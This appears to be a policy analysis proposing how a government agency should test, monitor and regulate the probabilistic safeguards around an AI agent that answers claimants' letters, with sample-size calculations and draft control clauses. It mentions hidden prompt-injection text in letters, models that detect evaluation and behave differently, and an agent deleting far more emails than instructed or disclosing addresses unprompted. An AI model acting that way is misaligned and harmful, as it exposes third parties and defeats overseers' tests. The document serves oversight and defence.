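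Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a program that has not yet failed is likely to keep working. If we know only that it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program therefore has even odds of running another billion hours without failure only after it has already run a billion hours without one. By the same reasoning, after 30,000 letters without a failure, there is still a 25% chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000.

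The formula also gives a rough way to interpret the results of an attack test. If successful attacks occur at a steady rate and testers find none in 400 hours, there is an even chance that another 400 hours of the same work would produce one. Testers who learn from their failures could succeed sooner.

Despite these results, testing could still support the vendor's figure of 1 in 10,000 for ordinary mail. Butler and Finelli were concerned with failure rates below one in ten million per hour, and they accepted that testing can demonstrate very high reliability for slow systems that can be tested quickly. Software can send thousands of letters through a model in an hour. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected that readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000, when the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the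 confidence required.

Checking the results may take more work than running the tests. If a caseworker needs five minutes to decide whether a reply discloses anything about a third person, 30,000 replies take 2,500 hours. The agency could test with deliberately improper drafts, for which it already knows the right answer, but somebody has to write them and make them realistic. It could use another model as the judge, but a judge that misses the same disclosures as the approving model would give it a perfect score. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011, that as computers made long tests easier to run, doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results became the main limit.

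The benefits agency would reach the limit if it wanted to be 95% sure of a whole year without a disclosure. It sends about 2.5 million replies a year, so the disclosure rate could be no higher than about 1 in 49 million replies. To support that claim by testing alone, the agency would need nearly 150 million test replies without a failure, all of them correctly judged.

### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

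The usual approach is to combine testing with other evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets a stated goal. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and writes down the assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them. Britain's Ministry of Defence has asked software contractors for assurance cases instead of prescribing every step of their work.

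The agency's main claim might be that fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies to ordinary letters disclose another person's information, and that an attack would cost more than it is worth. The supporting claims could look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can open only cases that list the sender | Code review and tests of the database server | The case list may contain mistakes |
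| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts are improper | 2,995 drafts answering randomly chosen letters, none improper | Reviewers may overlook a disclosure |
| The approving model misses fewer than 1% of improper drafts | 299 improper drafts, all rejected | The test drafts may be easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes |
| An attack takes more effort than a record is worth | Results from independent testers at several levels of effort | Somebody may find a better method |
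| The system in use is the one that was tested | Version records and a contract that forbids unannounced changes | The vendor may change the model anyway |

Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1% gives 1 in 100,000 replies. The agency needs about 3,300 tests to support both figures, compared with 300,000 to support the result directly. Each figure has 95% confidence, so the agency can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

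The saving depends on the approving model being as good at catching the agent's real mistakes as it is at catching the test drafts. If the same kind of caseworker's note confuses both models, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini had the same reservation about calculating a system's reliability from its parts, because the result depends on how well the designer understands the way the parts interact. An assurance case gives the reviewer a specific assumption to test, though it doesn't remove that doubt. She could collect the improper drafts the agent actually produces and see how many the approving model catches.

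A vendor's good record is only limited evidence that its next model will be reliable. If ten earlier versions of a model all met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. The formula also assumes that the new version resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one kind, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They also complained that engineers often combine the evidence informally and unconvincingly. An assurance case can have the same weakness, since its author usually wants the system approved.

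Some safety standards instead set a target failure rate and prescribe stricter working practices as the target gets stricter. Princeton University recommended one such standard, IEC 61508, as a model for matching requirements to consequences. That approach is sensible, but Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the standard's users still could not agree on how much reliability to infer when a system's makers had followed the practices. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 itself acknowledges that testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. NIST could repeat this mistake if it set a strict limit on the share of attacks on agents that a control may miss, then accepted a completed checklist as proof that the control met it.

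Littlewood and Strigini preferred to admit the shortfall. If nobody can show that a system meets a strict requirement, the authorities can refuse to deploy it or openly set a weaker requirement, at least for its early life. In the agency's case, admitting the shortfall would mean telling claimants that the evidence supports a rate of 1 disclosure in 100,000 ordinary replies, or about 25 a year, and letting the people responsible decide whether faster answers are worth that risk.

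## What monitoring should follow acceptance?

An authorizing official who accepts a rate of 1 disclosure in 100,000 ordinary replies is relying on tests of particular model versions and on one period's mail. The rate can rise even if nobody changes the models, their instructions or the controls. Suppose all the agent's improper drafts come from the 10% of letters that require it to quote a caseworker's note, and a change in the law makes those letters three times as common. The agent will then write three times as many improper drafts.

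Attackers also learn, and a wording that gets a record out of the agent can spread through an online forum in a day. The acceptance test gives no information about that wording. Updates change the controls, for example when the vendor replaces a model, an official adds a sentence to the standing instructions, or a programmer gives the agent a tool for attaching documents. Even an improvement can open a gap, as happened when Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier.

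### What federal rules already require

NIST's 2011 guide to continuous monitoring, SP 800-137, uses "continuous" to mean often enough to support decisions about risk. Depending on the control, that could mean checking once a year or more than once a day. NIST advises agencies to check more often on controls that change frequently, perform a critical function or have known weaknesses. The benefits agency's approving model meets all three criteria.

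Control CA-7, which is in all three SP 800-53 baselines, makes this advice a requirement. The agency must choose metrics, decide how often to measure them, analyse and respond to the results, and report to named officials. Unlike AC-3, CA-7 has a blank that could hold a failure rate, so the agency could already write "share of audited drafts that disclose another person's record" into its security plan. CM-4(2) requires agencies with moderate- or high-impact systems to verify the affected controls after a change.

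Most agencies use CA-7 to track things that software can detect on a machine, such as missing patches and unresolved vulnerabilities. A scanner can report which version of the approving model is running, but it can't check the model's decisions on yesterday's replies until someone establishes what the right decisions were.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. A wrongful disclosure could belong to at least three of these, so an agency that assigns each category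 to a different office may find that no office counts disclosures.

Participants wanted standards for monitoring but had none. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another didn't know what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also found that suitable metrics depend heavily on the use, which makes shared tools hard to build. They did not recommend a method, so an agency has to design its own monitoring scheme. The example below is for the correspondence agent.

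### Logging

The agency starts by recording every action the agent takes or attempts. Each entry gives the agent's own identifier, the person it was acting for, the letter that prompted the action, the permission that allowed it, and the versions of the model and instructions in use. Each entry also includes the scores and decisions of the input classifier and the approving model. Without the version numbers, the agency couldn't tell whether a series of disclosures began with an update.

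The entry should also include a reason. The most dependable reasons, such as "case 4471 lists the sender as representative", come from ordinary software. The agent can add its own explanation, but a hostile letter may have influenced that text, so an investigator should treat it as a lead to check. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Another SP 800-53 control, AU-9, already requires agencies to protect logs from unauthorized changes.

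AWS (2026), in incident response slides hosted by NIST, lists three records to check for gaps: the prompts sent to a model, the model's lineage (where it came from and how it has changed), and traces of what the agent did. AWS also advises organisations to keep logs at least as long as they usually take to detect a problem. If the former wife learns of a disclosure only when her ex-husband turns up at her new address two months later, an agency that deletes its logs after 30 days will no longer have a record of it.

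### Auditing a random sample

Caseworkers then read a random sample of the agent's drafts, taken before the approving model sees them, and label each one proper or improper. The sample has to be random because complaints and alarms reveal only the failures that somebody noticed.

The agency accepted the agent on evidence that at most 1 draft in 1,000 is improper, and it would want to notice if that rate doubled. If p₀ is the accepted rate and p₁ the higher one, the approximate number of drafts to audit is

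n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate. For an accepted rate of 0.1% and a doubled rate of 0.2%, n is about 8,000. The agency would expect 8 improper drafts at the accepted rate and 16 at the doubled rate. If it investigates whenever it finds 13 or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 6% of audits when the rate has not risen, and it will detect the change in about 81% of audits when the rate has doubled.

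| Accepted rate | Rate to notice | Audits needed | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 800 | 66 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 | 670 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | about 800,000 | 67,000 hours |

The agency can't monitor its overall disclosure rate of 1 in 100,000 this way, because the reading would take more than 30 people a full year. It can monitor the two rates that determine it, the agent's rate of improper drafts and the approving model's miss rate.

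A doubling in the rate of improper drafts can also do harm before the audit detects it. If caseworkers read 400 drafts a day, they need 20 working days to read 8,000. In that time the agent writes 200,000 drafts, and about 400 of them are improper instead of 200.

The agency can save time by sampling more heavily from the letters where it expects errors. If all the improper drafts come from the tenth of letters that involve caseworkers' notes, the rate among those letters is 1%, and about 800 audits would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. The agency should still read some of the other drafts, in case it is wrong about where the errors are.

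Reviewers make mistakes too. If they overlook half of the disclosures, the measured rate is half the true one. If they wrongly label 1 proper draft in 1,000 as improper, about half of the drafts they flag will actually be proper. A second reader can recheck the few drafts the first flags, but to find out what the first reader overlooks, the agency has to slip in drafts whose correct label it already knows.

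### Planting tests

Random audits reveal little about the approving model because few of the drafts it reviews are improper. The agency therefore plants improper drafts among the real ones, using invented claimants and addresses that the agency controls, so that nobody is harmed if the model approves one. SP 800-53 has an optional control for testing monitoring tools, SI-4(9), but none of the baselines include it.

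Suppose the agency plants 20 improper drafts every morning. If the approving model still misses 1%, two or more will get through on about 1.7% of mornings, or roughly four times in a working year. Two misses in one morning are therefore a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the miss rate has jumped to 50%, at least two drafts will almost certainly get through on the first morning. At 10%, the chance is about 61% each morning. Smaller changes take longer to detect, but after 40 working days the agency has 800 results, enough to notice a rise from 1% to 2%.

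The agency should also plant hostile letters to test the input classifier and the agent together. The letters' wording and timing need to vary. Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, and such models may behave differently in ordinary use. Letters that all came from the same invented family would be easy to recognise.

Planted letters cover only attacks the agency already knows about, so the agency should add new attacks as researchers publish them and bring back outside testers from time to time.

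### Comparing the results with the accepted rate

The agency should decide which results will make it act before it sees them, because afterwards it can always find a reason to wait for more data. It also has to allow for repeated checks, which make false alarms more likely. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years (1 − 0.95^12). One solution is to follow an unusual result with a second audit of the same size, and suspend the agent only if that result is unusual too. This reduces the false alarm rate to about 0.25% per pair of audits, but it also reduces the chance of confirming a real doubling from 80% to 64%.

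Some events should lead to action whatever the rate. If the agent sends a woman's new address to a man under a court order to stay away from her, the agency should stop that kind of reply at once, even if the year's disclosures are still within the 25 it expected.

Verifying a repair is also harder than with ordinary software. According to Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, traditional incident response assumes that a defect maps to a line of code and that engineers can verify a patch by replaying the failure. But if a letter caused a disclosure in one run out of five, a single replay would have an 80% chance of showing no disclosure even if the repair had done nothing. The agency would need 14 clean replays to bring that chance below 5% (0.8^14 is about 4.4%), and those replays would test only one letter.

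### Re-testing after changes

Changes can happen between scheduled tests, so the agency lists the events that require a new test. These would include a new version of any of the models, an edit to the instructions, a different blocking threshold, a new tool or data source, a marked change in the mix of letters, and the publication of an attack that works on a similar system.

Repeating the full acceptance test after every edited sentence would be too expensive. The agency could first run the old and new configurations on the same few hundred saved drafts and letters and review the cases where their results differ. If the new version approves something the old one blocked, or if the change affects what the agent can reach, the agency repeats the full test. It should always do so when the model changes.

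Under this arrangement, the agency has to know when something has changed. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about having to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and about new features in products they already used. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of changes and keep the old version available during the test. The morning's planted drafts give some protection if the vendor forgets to give notice.

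### False alarms from a rare event

The agency could also have another model read all the replies overnight and flag suspected disclosures. At the accepted rate, a million replies contain ten disclosures. Suppose the overnight model catches 90% of disclosures and wrongly flags 0.5% of proper replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that disclose a record | 9 | 1 | 10 |
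| Proper replies | about 5,000 | about 994,990 | 999,990 |

Only about one alarm in 560 is true. The agency sends a million replies in 100 working days, so a reviewer would receive 50 alarms a day and find a real disclosure about once every 11 days. A reviewer who has dismissed 500 false alarms in a row will probably dismiss the next one unread because of consent fatigue.

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 9 in a million for half of the alarms to be true. A slower second check could help. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 10% of the true ones, about 250 false alarms and 8 true ones would remain. That seems worthwhile for an overnight detector, because its alarms come after the replies have gone out, so missing one more disclosure would delay the response to it but not cause it.

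### Monitoring the monitors

A model that monitors an agent is itself a probabilistic control. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models in testing, because people can't read so much data. Johnson (2026) reports this testimony in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, and also reports that NIST, NSA and CISA, in their joint practices, caution against relying solely on AI systems for this work.

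NIST, NSA and CISA treat "Validate and Secure Monitors" as a separate practice from monitoring for unexpected activity. Organisations that test their controls by attacking them should use AI systems as attackers only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm a critical system. Organisations should also work with independent outside auditors, who Johnson reports would assess the monitoring as part of their task.

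The benefits agency would validate the overnight monitor as it does the approving model, by measuring its miss and false alarm rates on planted replies. Securing the monitor means preventing the agent from altering it, its instructions or the records it reads. The monitor also has to resist hostile text, since the white line in the man's letter could contain a sentence addressed to any model that reviews the case. The agency could show the monitor only the reply and the list of people in the file. The monitor would then have less context, but this would remove the letter-writer's most direct way of influencing it.

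A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing, so the mail server could hold replies whenever the monitor fails to report. Similarly, an entropy source has to stop its output when it fails.

*Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, reports that in March 2026 OpenAI described a system that monitored about 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, with a model reviewing each session within 30 minutes of its end. The 99.9% figure is the share of activity the monitor saw. It doesn't measure how much misconduct the monitor recognised. The delay also matters because the correspondence agent, at 10,000 replies in an eight-hour day, sends about 625 every half-hour.

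### What is normal for an agent?

Many security products look for departures from normal behaviour instead of specific known attacks. They need a baseline, a description of what the system does when nothing is wrong. In *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, Geller (2026) reported in November on a survey by the security firm Abnormal AI. In the survey, 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. More than four in ten businesses investing in behavioural monitoring were directing it at agents. Abnormal AI sells security products and so has an interest in such findings, but the result is plausible because an agent may take a different route to the same goal each time.

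Data from traditional security tools may not help much either. These tools record network traffic, logins, file changes and running programs, but Microsoft notes that AI incidents produce different signals. When the correspondence agent improperly discloses a record, it logs in correctly, queries the database and sends one email to an approved address, as it does for a proper reply.

The agency can set a baseline more easily than a company whose agents do a bit of everything. It can record how many cases the agent opens per letter, how many queries it makes, how long its replies are and how often the server refuses its requests. A letter that led the agent to try to open 40 cases would stand out at once. But none of these measurements would reveal one sentence about the former wife in a reply to her ex-husband, so the baseline can't replace the audit.

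The baseline also becomes outdated when the model changes. A new version might make 30 queries where the old one made 12, without doing anything wrong. Before putting the new version into service, the agency could run it on saved letters for a few days to build a new baseline. Setting higher alarm limits to fit the new model would be quicker but could hide a real problem.

### What counts as a reportable failure?

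Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions of an incident don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers an occurrence that either jeopardizes information or a system "without lawful authority", or violates or imminently threatens to violate the law or a security policy. Traditional attacks easily fit the first part. An agent that acts with a valid token and within its permissions may not, although a disclosure could still qualify under the second part if it broke privacy law. The agent that deleted 620 emails instead of 30 is harder to classify, because it had permission for every deletion and may not have violated any written policy.

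The October definition of a "control incident" depends on whether anyone directed the agent's action, not on whether the action was authorized. An agent causes a control incident if it takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for defining the task or ensuring human oversight. The incident can occur in development, evaluation or use, and need not affect outsiders. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore don't treat actions that result from prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident.

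A near-miss is an occurrence that didn't become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Applied to the cases in hand, the definitions give roughly these results:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the agent send the former wife's record | Yes | No, because an attacker directed it |
| The agent copies her address from a note without any prompting | Yes, if this breaks privacy law or a security policy | Yes, if it is significant |
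| The agent deletes 620 emails instead of 30 | Doubtful | Arguable, because the user did give an instruction |
| The approving model blocks an improper draft | Not usually | A near-miss at most |

The new definition fills much of the gap that Anthropic and Microsoft described, but the agency has to know the cause before it can choose a category. On the day the former wife complains, the agency may know only that her address was disclosed. It would be safer to report the disclosure first and classify it after examining the letter. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect, so some cases may never fit a category neatly.

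Summaries of the definition already differ. The announcement by NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Alone, this wording would include many prompt injections and exclude an agent that disabled a control without consequences, whereas the joint document does the opposite. NIST also proposed two incident response workstreams, one for attacks on AI and another for AI misuse and malfunction that focuses particularly on national security and public safety. Neither might cover an accidental disclosure of a benefits record, which could easily be left out of both.

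"Significant" has no threshold yet, because NIST, NSA and CISA left severity scores for future work. The definition of a near-miss could also be too broad for routine use. At 1 improper draft in 1,000, the approving model should block about ten a day. If each one counted as a near-miss, the agency would file about 2,500 reports a year about a control that was working. It would be more useful for the agency to publish the number of blocked drafts as a statistic and report a near-miss only when the approving model let a draft through and the official happened to catch it.

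Failures still need to be reported even when they are expected. The official's acceptance of 25 disclosures a year does not make any one of them lawful or harmless. The person whose record was disclosed needs to know, and she may find out before the agency does. The October practices recommend a way for outsiders to report incidents, which for this agency could be a telephone number on every letter.

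### How much monitoring is enough?

Nicholls proposed to NIST that monitoring should be proportional to an agency's reliance on an agent's norms. He gave no formula, but an agency can estimate its reliance by asking how much harm would follow, and how soon, if the control stopped working today.

If the approving model began to approve everything, about ten improper replies a day would go out unless the official caught them, and the agency would use up its yearly allowance of 25 disclosures in two and a half days. Checking the model once a month would therefore be far too infrequent. Testing it with 20 planted drafts each morning would be about right. For uploads to a stranger's website, the input classifier is only an additional barrier, so a monthly check may be enough as long as the agency also confirms that the network rule is in place. The classifier needs closer attention for disclosures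 in the reply.

An agency's reliance on a model can also change while the model stays the same. If the official who clicks "send" starts approving replies in batches, the agency depends more on the approving model and should test it more.

The workload is moderate for an agency of this size. Four audits of 8,000 drafts each take about 2,700 hours a year at five minutes per draft, and reviewing the overnight monitor's 12,500 alarms takes another 1,000 hours. That is about two full-time reviewers, not counting the people who write the planted drafts. Reading all 2.5 million replies at the same rate would take about 208,000 hours. A small office that sends 5,000 letters a year would need more than a year and a half of mail for one audit of 8,000. It could pool its results with other offices that use the same configuration, or keep a person in charge of every reply. NIST's workshops and literature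 review also identified money, computing power and the shortage of qualified staff as barriers to monitoring.

Privacy limits how much an agency can log, whatever its budget. A complete log duplicates claimants' letters and files, and the auditors who check for disclosures have to read about people's illnesses, debts and marriages. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes a trade-off between privacy and granularity, in which more detailed monitoring reveals more about individuals. The agency can store case numbers in the log and leave the text in the case system, delete full drafts after a few months but keep the scores and labels for longer, and record who views the logs. These measures reduce the exposure, but deleting drafts makes later investigations harder because the drafts can't be replayed.

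Sending the logs to the vendor is harder to justify. The vendor could use them to find out why the approving model failed, but activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation can't legally share without consent. The agency could instead send a reconstructed case with invented names. It would have to check that the reconstructed case still makes the model fail, which may take many runs.

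## How could the requirement be written?

No federal rule requires the benefits agency to plant test drafts, hire outside attackers or count its disclosures. A standard could require all three in about a page, and the illustrative clauses below show one way to write it. NIST has not drafted, proposed or endorsed these clauses, and it had published no overlay for agents by early December 2026.

### Blanks in the catalogue

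The blanks in SP 800-53 controls, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters, already let an agency put its own numbers into a requirement. An agency may fill an "assignment" blank with any value. NIST's glossary entry *assignment operation* gives two examples, a list of people to notify and the frequency of a test. If the blank is a "selection", the agency must choose from a printed list.

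Once the agency has filled in a blank, the value becomes part of the control. The assessor then tests the system against the completed sentence, as NIST explains in the catalogue. An agency may use one control several times with different values, so it could set one maximum miss rate for disclosures of income and a lower one for home addresses. Laws, executive orders and policies can also prescribe the value, according to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, a companion to the catalogue. The same blank could therefore hold a national limit or one set by the agency.

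An overlay can set such values for many similar systems, but NIST considers overlays unsuitable for a single system. An agent overlay would therefore contain the clauses and perhaps some default values, and the benefits agency would put its own numbers in its security plan.

The requirement could follow the format of the January outline for predictive AI, which uses the same fields for every control (NIST, 2026). The table compares the outline's entry on vulnerability scanning with an invented entry for probabilistic controls.

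| Field | RA-5, vulnerability scanning (NIST's outline) | Probabilistic controls (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes | No |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation can build on its existing scanning | AC-6 is in place and the agent has its own credentials |
| Values | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk | Blanks in clauses (a) to (f) |
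| Discussion | What is unusual about predictive AI | The reason for each clause |
| Attack ID | Two entries in NIST's attack taxonomy | Entries in the new index of attacks on agents |

The index in the last field comes from the draft taxonomy that NIST released in November.

The invented entry is an enhancement (an optional addition to an existing control) to AC-6, least privilege. An organisation that selects an enhancement must also select the control it extends, so an agency that adopted the rules for classifiers would also have to keep permissions tight. This matters most for low-impact systems, whose baseline leaves out AC-6. An enhancement also gets its own assessment finding, so a classifier's results would not be counted under AC-3, access enforcement.

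The overlay would also have to define which agents it covers. ExecutiveGov reported that the example in NIST's 2025 concept paper was an office assistant that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows. A definition based on that example could leave out an agent that answers letters from strangers, so the illustration covers any agent that reads text from outside the organisation.

### Six clauses

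SP 800-53 phrases its requirements as commands, and these clauses do the same.

> (a) List every probabilistic control the agent's security depends on, the harms it should prevent, and its role against each harm: [Selection: sole barrier; additional barrier; detector].

The benefits agency would have to list its input classifier twice, because the classifier's role against uploads differs from its role against disclosures. It would also have to list the official who clicks "send". An assessor can check whether the list is complete by comparing it with the agent's instructions and the code that calls each classifier.

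> (b) For [Assignment: organization-defined severe or irreversible actions], including any that could foreseeably lead to death or serious injury, destroy an official record, or transfer money that cannot be recovered, enforce a deterministic control that stops the agent even if every probabilistic control fails.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) proves that no finite set of guardrails stops every harmful prompt, so an agency that can't tolerate a harm even once needs a different kind of barrier. The clause lists particular kinds of action because "irreversible" alone would cover too much. Nobody can recall an email, so a ban on every irreversible action would stop the agent from sending any.

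Clause (b) also prevents an agency from dropping a permission check and naming a classifier as its replacement. An agency may replace a baseline control with a "compensating control" if it explains why and accepts the risk. NIST expects the compensating control to give equivalent or comparable protection, but an agency under pressure might interpret "comparable" loosely.

Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a mandated enforcement layer could give a lasting advantage to firms whose products already match it. Clause (b) reduces this risk by leaving the method open. An agency could comply by using a narrow token, an allowlist or a sandbox, or by not giving the agent the tool. The clause still favours companies that sell permission systems over those that rely on a model's training. The results of adaptive attacks justify that preference for severe harms, but may not always do so. NIST advises anyone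 writing an overlay to state how long it will be in effect and which events should prompt an update. An expiry date would make NIST reconsider the rule if better designs appeared.

> (c) For each sole barrier, state the failure rate per [Assignment: organization-defined unit], its upper confidence bound, how testers chose the cases, and the attempts, hours and skill that went into the attack test. Keep the bound for ordinary use below [Assignment: organization-defined maximum].

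A limit of 1% can look more exact than it is, so the clause requires the test conditions beside the number. An agency would also do better to write "no misses in 299 drafts" than a percentage with two decimal places. Leaving the number out would not remove the uncertainty, and the official would still depend on the control while knowing less about it.

> (d) Treat acceptance as void after [Selection (one or more): a new model version; a change to the instructions or blocking threshold; a new tool or data source; publication of a successful attack on a similar system; [Assignment: organization-defined period]] until the organization has repeated [Assignment: organization-defined tests].

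NIST cautions in its outline that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behavior, and the same is true of an agent. A published attack belongs on the list because it can invalidate old test results even when the system hasn't changed. The agency can use the second blank to match the test to the event. While acceptance is void, the agent loses only the permissions that depended on it.

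> (e) Measure the failure rate every [Assignment: organization-defined period]. If it exceeds [Assignment: organization-defined withdrawal rate], withdraw [Assignment: organization-defined permissions] within [Assignment: organization-defined time].

The withdrawal rate has to be higher than the accepted rate, or chance results would keep suspending the agent. The time limit matters because the agent sends more than a thousand replies an hour. Withdrawal also depends on the agent having its own credentials, as NIST recommended in August. If the agent signs in with an employee's password, the agency can't cut off the agent without also cutting off the employee.

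> (f) Record which authorizing official accepts the remaining risk, how many failures the official expects in a year, whom they would harm, and when the acceptance expires.

An authorizing official who accepts a security plan already agrees to its controls, but in a plan of several hundred pages he could easily overlook that a single model is the only control on disclosure to a claimant. The clause requires him to sign a statement of the expected harm and to name the people who would suffer it, such as the former wife, who never chose to deal with the agent.

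### The correspondence agent, completed

The benefits agency might fill in the clauses like this, using the invented test results from earlier sections:

| Clause | Entry in the security plan |
|---|---|
| (a) | Sole barrier against disclosures in a reply: the agent's instructions and training, the input classifier, the approving model and the official. Additional barrier against uploads: the input classifier. Detector: the overnight model |
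| (b) | Deleting records, redirecting payments, and replying on any case with a protected address. A read-only token prevents the first two, and the database server withholds protected cases from the agent |
| (c) | The approving model misses fewer than 1% of improper drafts (no misses in 299, 95% confidence). Outside testers obtained a record in 5 of 40 scenarios within 100 attempts and in 11 within 1,000 |
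| (d) | Any event on the list, or 12 months |
| (e) | 20 planted drafts each morning. After two misses, the agent loses access to caseworkers' notes within 15 minutes |
| (f) | The authorizing official accepts up to 25 accidental disclosures a year, which would harm claimants and people named in their files |

Two misses in a morning will sometimes happen by chance, so the agency also needs a rule for restoring access. It could plant another 100 drafts and restore access if the model misses no more than three. A model that still misses 1% of drafts would pass this check 98% of the time, while one whose miss rate had risen to 10% would pass less than 1% of the time.

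The attack results in clause (c) are too poor for the official to let the agent reply on its own when the reply draws on caseworkers' notes. He can still let it give out payment dates. For letters asking about those dates, the server issues a token that covers only fixed fields in the sender's own case, so no wording can extract another person's record.

The permitted actions also depend on how much harm a failure would cause. In the next table, three offices run the same agent. The low-impact office issues park permits and holds little more than names and dates. The high-impact office compensates victims of violent crime, and a leaked address could lead to someone's death. "With approval" means software holds the action until an official approves it. "Not at all" means the agent lacks the permission, and an official does the work from the case file instead.

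| Action | Low: park permits | Moderate: benefits | High: crime victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send published information, such as opening hours | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Give the sender a date or sum from a fixed field in her own case | Alone | Alone | With approval |
| Explain a decision, using free-text notes | Alone | With approval | Not at all |
| Correct the sender's phone number, keeping the old one on file | Alone | Not at all | Not at all |
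| Answer a relative whom the case doesn't list | With approval | Not at all | Not at all |
| Reply on a case with a protected address | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Delete a record or redirect a payment | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |

The same action, such as changing a phone number, can need different treatment in different places. At the park office, a wrong number is a nuisance, and staff can restore the old one. At the benefits agency, a fraudster who changed a claimant's number might receive her sign-in codes.

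The row on free-text notes is the hardest to defend. A strict assessor could argue that any leaked address might lead to violence, so clause (b) should keep the benefits agency's agent away from all such notes. To allow any access, the illustration relies on the word "foreseeably" and on the protected-address flag. If a woman has fled her husband but told no official, her record has no flag, and her only protection is the models and the official who clicks "send". For the crime victims' office, the danger is foreseeable in every case, so its agent never sees the notes.

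Limiting approval to risky replies also makes it practical. About a tenth of the benefits agency's letters, or 1,000 a day, require caseworkers' notes. Reviewing those replies at five minutes each would take about 83 hours a day, the work of ten officials. Reviewing all 10,000 at that pace would take more than a hundred officials. But each of the ten would still make about 100 decisions a day, enough to cause consent fatigue. The agency should therefore plant improper drafts among the officials' work as well and record their miss rate under clause (c).

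### Who should choose the maximum?

NIST could fill the blank in clause (c) with a national number, let the agency choose the number, or delete the limit and require only disclosure.

A national number would be simple. Vendors would have one target, a small agency would not have to work out its own, and buyers could compare products. NIST did this for fingerprints. The trouble is that the right number depends on how many replies an office sends and how many disclosures it can accept, which can differ widely even at one impact level. Suppose that 1 draft in 1,000 is improper at each of these offices, and that the approving model is all that stops those drafts:

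| Office | Replies a year | Disclosures it will accept | Maximum miss rate | Improper drafts to reject without a miss (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park permits (low) | 20,000 | 5 a year | 25% | 11 |
| Benefits (moderate) | 2.5 million | 25 a year | 1% | 299 |
| Housing aid (moderate) | 200,000 | 1 every two years | 0.25% | 1,197 |

A national limit of 1% would suit the benefits agency, but it would allow the housing office four times as many disclosures as it is willing to accept and make the park office test 27 times as many drafts as it needs.

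A fixed limit also gives vendors a reason to tune a product until it passes a known test. A laboratory can make this harder by keeping some of the cases secret and replacing them every year, and the agency's own planted drafts help because the vendor never sees them. Dropping the limit would not solve the problem, since vendors would still compete on the published rates.

If the agency chooses the number, it can base it on the harm, as in the table. This would fit current practice. In the January outline, NIST expects organisations not to deploy models that fall short of the organisations' own quality metrics. Friedman (2024), in *Final update to NIST CUI publications features 'organization-defined parameters'*, reported that NIST had added blanks for agencies to fill in to its requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information, so that agencies could decide what met their needs.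 But an agency in a hurry could write in whatever rate its preferred vendor already achieves. Publishing the calculation behind the number would discourage that. Agencies with similar work could also agree on shared values, which NIST encourages, and a vendor would then face a few limits instead of dozens.

Requiring disclosure of a control's failure rate without setting a limit is the most honest choice when nobody knows what the limit should be, and NIST took this approach to ε in differential privacy. But an official could then accept any rate, including one that nobody outside the agency would defend.

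The choice can differ for ordinary errors and attacks. An agency can measure ordinary errors by sampling its own mail, so a limit on them has a clear meaning, and the agency is best placed to set it. Attack results depend so much on the testers' skill and time that a maximum rate would mostly reward vendors who hired weak testers. Clause (c) therefore requires disclosure of the attack results but sets no limit on them. NIST would set the method for both, including the units and the level of confidence, and would apply clause (b) everywhere. This is less simple than a national number, but clause (b), the one uniform rule, would cover the worst harms.

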